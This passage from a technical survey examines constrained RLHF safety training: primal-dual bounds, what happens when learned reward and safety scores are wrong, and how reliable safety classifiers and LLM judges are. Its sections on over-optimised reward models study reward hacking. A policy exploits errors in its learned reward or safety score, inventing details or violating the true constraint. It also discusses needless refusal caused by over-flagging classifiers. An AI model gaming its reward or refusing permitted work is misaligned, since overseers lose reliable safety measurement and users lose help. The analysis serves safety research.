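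The network result also measures distance from the best policy in the network's class rather than from π*, and the loss from imperfect imitation adds to that distance. The proof treats the class as convex, meaning that any mixture of two network policies is also a network policy. Li and colleagues assume only that the set of allowed weights is convex, which does not imply that the policy class is convex.

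Their experiment is more encouraging than the bound. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the Beaver scoring models and used the shortcut to update the multiplier. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both reward and safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the result is decent evidence that optimistic updates tolerate a badly chosen step size, but not that they beat a well-tuned standard method.

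## When the reward and safety scores are wrong

The bounds in the previous section treat the reward and safety scores as correct. In practice, both come from models fitted to human judgements, so the constrained optimum for the learned scores can differ from the one for the true scores. Training aims at the learned optimum, and the published gaps discussed so far measure distance from it. A true gap uses the true scores to compare the trained policy with the true optimum. For the problem without constraints, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines such a gap by using the true reward to compare the best policy for the learned reward with the best policy for the true reward. It gives one version with the KL penalty and one without.

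### One wrong safety score

Suppose the rewards in the three-response example are right, but the safety model makes one mistake. The answer it scores +1 is unsafe and should score −1, perhaps because it gives dangerous instructions in polite language. Training uses the same scores as before, so a perfectly trained policy again gives the three responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and both of its learned gaps are zero.

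Only refusals are truly safe, and the reference policy refuses a quarter of the time. The tuned policy must be at least as safe on average, so it must refuse at least that often, but it refuses only a sixth of the time. Its true violation is 1/6. The true optimum refuses exactly a quarter of the time and gives the two unsafe answers with probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.11, a ratio of 6 to 1. Its regularised reward is 1.155.

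| Policy | Learned reward gap | Learned utility gap | True reward gap | True utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.029 | 0 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Perfectly trained | 0 | 0 | 0.057 | −0.167 |
| True optimum | −0.057 | −0.286 | 0 | 0 |

The trained policy is less safe and earns less reward than the true optimum. The reference policy meets the true constraint, so closing the gap on the learned scores caused the trained policy to violate it. On the learned scores, the true optimum appears to violate the constraint in exchange for higher reward.

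*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports the same result in simulated navigation tasks. An agent trained against a Bradley-Terry cost model reduced its learned cost to the limit, but its true cost stayed above the limit.

### Which errors matter

Let e be the learned safety score of a response minus its true score. When the constraint is a margin over the reference policy,

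true violation = E_π[e] − E_ref[e] − slack on the learned scores

If the result is negative, the policy actually meets the constraint. In the example, e is 2 for the mis-scored answer and zero otherwise, so the violation is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. An error matters only if the tuned policy gives the mis-scored responses more or less often than the reference policy does, so a constant error cancels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about rewards.

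Optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. Raising a response's combined score by 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e⁵ ≈ 148. If all other scores are equal, a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time then appears 60% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reference policy produces the worst of three outputs only 2% of the time but the learned reward ranks it highest. That reward still correlates positively with quality across the reference policy's outputs, so an ordinary accuracy check would miss the error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the loss from a wrong reward depends on its accuracy among high-scoring responses rather than its average accuracy.

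### Bounds on the shortfall and the violation

Wachi and colleagues bound both kinds of damage in terms of how uncertain the scores are. With probability at least 1 − δ, their uncertainty quantifier Γ(x, y) is at least as large as the error in the score of response y to prompt x, for every x and y. To construct Γ, they assume that each true score is a weighted sum of d known features, with a weight vector of length at most B. This gives Γ(x, y) = αU(x, y), where U is small if the training comparisons often varied the features that the response has, and large if they rarely did. For paired comparisons, α grows roughly like e^B √d. The exponential arises because people almost always choose a response that is much better than the alternative, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

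Let λ̂ be the multiplier used in training and π̂ the resulting policy. The error in the combined score is at most

Γ̂ = α(U_r + λ* U_g) + B|λ* − λ̂|

where U_r and U_g refer to the reward data and the safety data. The bound on the violation is

violation ≤ E_π*[α U_g exp(2Γ̂/β)]

This holds only if π̂ already satisfies the constraint under the learned scores. Checking that takes extra work because Wachi and colleagues train no separate safety model, and with paired data the policies determine safety scores only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

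The exponential factor makes the bound very loose. Suppose the safety scores are off by 0.5 everywhere, the rewards and the multiplier are exact, λ* = 1 and β = 0.1. The factor exp(2Γ̂/β) is then e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the bound is about 11,000 points. But a policy that satisfies the learned constraint can violate the true one by at most 0.5, because its average safety score is off by at most that much. The exponential comes from converting an average over the responses of π̂ into an average over those of π*. A developer can avoid this conversion by having people label a sample of the tuned policy's responses and measuring the average error of the safety scores on that sample.

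Errors in the multiplier λ̂ also enter the bound's exponent. With B = 30, an error of 0.01 in λ̂ adds 0.3 to Γ̂ and multiplies the bound by e⁶ ≈ 400.

The bound on the reward shortfall has a different weakness. If b is the required safety level,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ −λ*b + E_π*[(αU_r + λ̂B) exp(2Γ̂/β)] + β ln E_π*[exp(Γ̂/β)]

When the scores and the multiplier are exactly right, the true gap is zero but the right side is λ*(B − b). In the original three-response example that is at least 0.69, more than the reward gap of any of the four imperfect policies in the earlier tables. The proof also contains a better result, a bound on β KL(π̂ ‖ π*), the first term in the formula for the reward gap, that falls to zero as the errors vanish. A direct argument, without the exponential, limits the same term to twice the largest error in the combined score, or 1 point in the illustration above.

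### Bounds for the whole training process

Wei and colleagues first posted their analysis in October 2025 and later revised it. They criticise three earlier analyses:

- Wachi and colleagues have no procedure for finding λ*, so the error in the multiplier can be unbounded.
- Zhang and colleagues study the limits of the network and leave out the error from learning scores from preferences.
- Huang and colleagues assume that the true optimum passes the constraint on the learned scores, which is hard to verify.

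The first criticism is slightly too strong. Wachi and colleagues restrict λ̂ to the range between zero and their upper bound on λ*, so the error is finite, but that bound can be very large if no known policy exceeds the required level by much. The second criticism is fair. The mis-scored example supports the third, since the true optimum in that example fails the learned constraint by 0.286.

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO) first tunes a policy for helpfulness alone. It then chooses a multiplier λ and trains a second policy on pairs of responses that people ranked for harm. The formula for the optimum implies that a response's harm equals its reward minus β ln(π/π_ref), all divided by λ, plus a constant for each prompt. The first policy's log-ratio stands in for the reward. Training adjusts the second policy until the harm scores implied by this formula predict people's rankings, so the method needs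 no separate harm model. The method then estimates the second policy's average harm from labels that mark single responses as harmful or harmless, and uses this estimate to raise or lower λ for the next round. The final output is an equal mixture of the policies from all K rounds.

With high probability, the mixture's reward gap and violation are both at most a term proportional to 1/√K plus an error that more rounds do not remove. (The reward bound has a further term for keeping λ above zero, which a developer can make as small as desired.) The lasting error has three sources:

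- **Learning from comparisons.** This part is large if π* or the trained policies give responses unlike those that people compared.
- **Estimating average harm.** The method reweights N labelled responses from the reference policy, with an error proportional to U√(|X||Y|/N). Here |X||Y| is the number of possible prompt-response pairs, and U is the largest ratio of a trained policy's probability to the reference policy's.
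- **Noise in the labels.** This part shrinks as people label each response more times.

The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model, strict feasibility and a known upper bound ρ on λ*. The bound can be loose. When Wei and colleagues raised the cap on the multiplier from 5 to 30, their results did not change, because the multiplier never reached 5.

The coverage requirement is much harder to meet. Wei and colleagues show that U is at most exp((2R + 4ρC)/β), where R and C are the largest reward and harm scores. With R, C and ρ all equal to 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. Even if U were 1, N would have to exceed the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which is enormous for a language model. The experiments used 1,024 labelled pairs of responses to update the multiplier.

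Some theories require coverage only near the reference policy. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* includes such a condition, which limits π/π_ref for every policy within a given KL divergence of π_ref. This is still a demanding condition, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large ratio. If the reference policy gives some response with probability e^(−100), a policy less than 1 nat away can give it 1% of the time, which makes the ratio greater than 10⁴¹.

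Wei and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage by collecting data during training. In each round, people compare responses from the current policy with responses from a fixed baseline policy. A bonus in the training objective favours responses that have appeared in few comparisons. The new bound contains neither U nor the coverage terms, but it still grows with |X||Y|. They tested this version only in a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 responses per prompt, where it beat the offline method and met the constraint. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound for that simulation is at least 53, but the rewards only range from −1.95 to 1.95, so the simulation is better evidence for collecting new data than the theorem is. They leave a version for language models to future work.

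A second method, PD-IPO, does not use the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces the reward of a response with the probability that people prefer it to a random response from the reference policy, and its harm with the probability that people find it more harmful than such a response. The constraint caps the average of this second probability. The guarantee again has a term in 1/√K and a reweighting error. The error from learning preferences grows only with the logarithm of |X||Y|, but the method needs comparisons for every possible response to every prompt. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues made this feasible by sampling a set of responses for each prompt beforehand.

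PD-IPO also solves a different problem, with a different optimum. A catastrophic answer and a mildly harmful one can count about the same if both have a probability near 1 of being judged worse than a typical reference response. PD-IPO would be a poor choice for a developer who cares most about rare disasters, although it prevents a few extreme scores from dominating the average.

### Over-optimised reward models

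In a classic 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, standing in for the true score, rose at first and then fell. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation changes the responses, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO shows the same pattern at high KL divergence even though it trains no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the problem, but each repetition helps less.

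Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what share of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models from the same two families, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold reward. The learned reward rose steadily throughout training, but after 600 steps the unmatched share was between 41% and 66%. In one run it had been only 7% at step 50.

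The gold reward levelled off in these runs and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. This fits their explanation, but they ran each of these settings only once.

The kind of damage depended on the reward model. Wang and colleagues asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

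| Policy | Reward model used in training | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gives higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to responses that look diligent, such as explanations of how to find the answer. Both predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly, yet they pushed the same policy towards opposite faults, so accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how a policy will fall short on true reward. These policies had fewer than two billion parameters and no safety constraint, and larger models may behave differently. But training a policy to meet a learned safety constraint also encourages it to exploit errors in the safety score.

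### Errors in safety classifiers

Many safety evaluations report the share of responses that a classifier flags as unsafe. If the true unsafe share is u, the flagged share is

u × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − u) × false-positive rate

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports one of the better published results, a classifier with a false positive rate of 4.0% and a false negative rate of 4.5% on the XSTest benchmark. Those rates are for prompts. If a classifier did equally well on responses and flagged 5% of them, only about 1.1% of all responses would be unsafe, and most of the flagged ones would be harmless.

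Comparing two policies removes most of this error if the error rates are the same for both. At these rates, the measured difference is 91.5% of the true one. But tuning against a classifier tends to raise the share of unsafe responses that it misses. In the mis-scored example, the true unsafe share rises from 75% for the reference policy to 83% for the trained policy. The safety model misses a third of the reference policy's unsafe responses and 40% of the trained policy's, so it measures an unsafe share of 50% for both.

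The performance of safety classifiers also varies between test sets. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that are flagged. Llama Guard 4 scores 98 on one set of prompts and 51 on another, and its weighted average over six sets is 65.5. WildGuard averages 77.8. An error rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on a developer's own prompts.

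Safety classifiers also differ in the direction of their errors. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 classifiers and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, err mostly by flagging safe text, while others, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, err mostly by missing unsafe text. Training against the first kind is likely to make a model refuse needlessly and fall short of the optimum on true reward, while training against the second kind is likely to make it violate the true safety constraint.

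Some of these apparent errors may come from the human labels rather than the scores. After a manual check of a sample, *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent mistakes to ambiguous or doubtful labels. If careful people disagree about whether a response is unsafe, its "true" safety score depends partly on how "unsafe" is defined, and so does the true gap.

### Independent judges

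A policy can exploit errors in the models used to train it, so a different judge should evaluate it. Wei and colleagues' main results use the Beaver reward and cost models, which were not used to train the policies but come from the same project as the policies' training data. Errors in that data could affect both training and evaluation. They also report evaluations by GPT-4, which was developed outside that project.

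Wachi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. Earlier work had used the same adversarial prompts for both. When Wachi and colleagues did this in their first experiments, GPT-4 rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. They also wanted to measure helpfulness on benign prompts because most real prompts are benign. The table gives win rates against the untuned Alpaca-7B.

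| Training | λ | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | adjusted in training | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |

Raising λ from 1 to 4 makes the models safer but less helpful, as the theory predicts, and the models at λ = 2 and λ = 4 beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The repeated ratings varied by little more than a point, but they covered the same prompts each time, so they don't show how much the results would vary with different prompts. With 83 prompts, a win rate of 80.5% has a 95% interval of about ±8.5 points from sampling noise alone, so the lead over Safe RLHF is only suggestive.

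A win rate counts how often one response beats another and ignores by how much, so it doesn't measure a gap in the units that training optimised. It also includes no KL penalty and no required level. Nobody knows what win rate the constrained optimum would have, though we can work it out in the original three-response example. Against the reference policy, with ties counted as half, π* has a win rate of 52% on reward and 50% on safety, so the best possible policy would look almost untrained in a table like the one above. A policy that always gives the unsafe answer has a win rate of 75% on reward.

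Separate prompts make the conversion even harder because J and the constraint both average over the same prompts. GPT-4 also applied its own standard for harmlessness. It was told to reward responses that follow the user's instructions and, once they are safe, to look for more helpful information, so the safety column partly measures helpfulness.

Even two measures of average harm can have very different scales. Wei and colleagues varied the limit on average harm in PD-DPO, which estimates harm from labels. Loosening the limit from 1.16 to 1.40 raised the reward from 1.4 to 8.1 and lowered the safety score from the Beaver cost model from 12.2 to 0.8. A change of 0.24 in the limit corresponded to a change of more than 11 points in the safety score, so subtracting the limit from that score would give a meaningless utility gap.

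The judges are fairly reliable on some tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, three language models agreed with the gold reward on 85–87% of pairs. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges matched human severity ratings of responses 86.7% of the time, while humans matched each other 84.3% of the time, but the validation set had only 80 samples.

Agreement can also be high just because the data is lopsided. If 85% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmful agrees with the experts 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests mental-health conversations, a language model agreed with experts on 78–87% of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges on about 350 safety prompts in six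 languages. The judges often contradicted one another, and the amount of disagreement depended on the safety criterion. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change which of two policies appears to violate a constraint.
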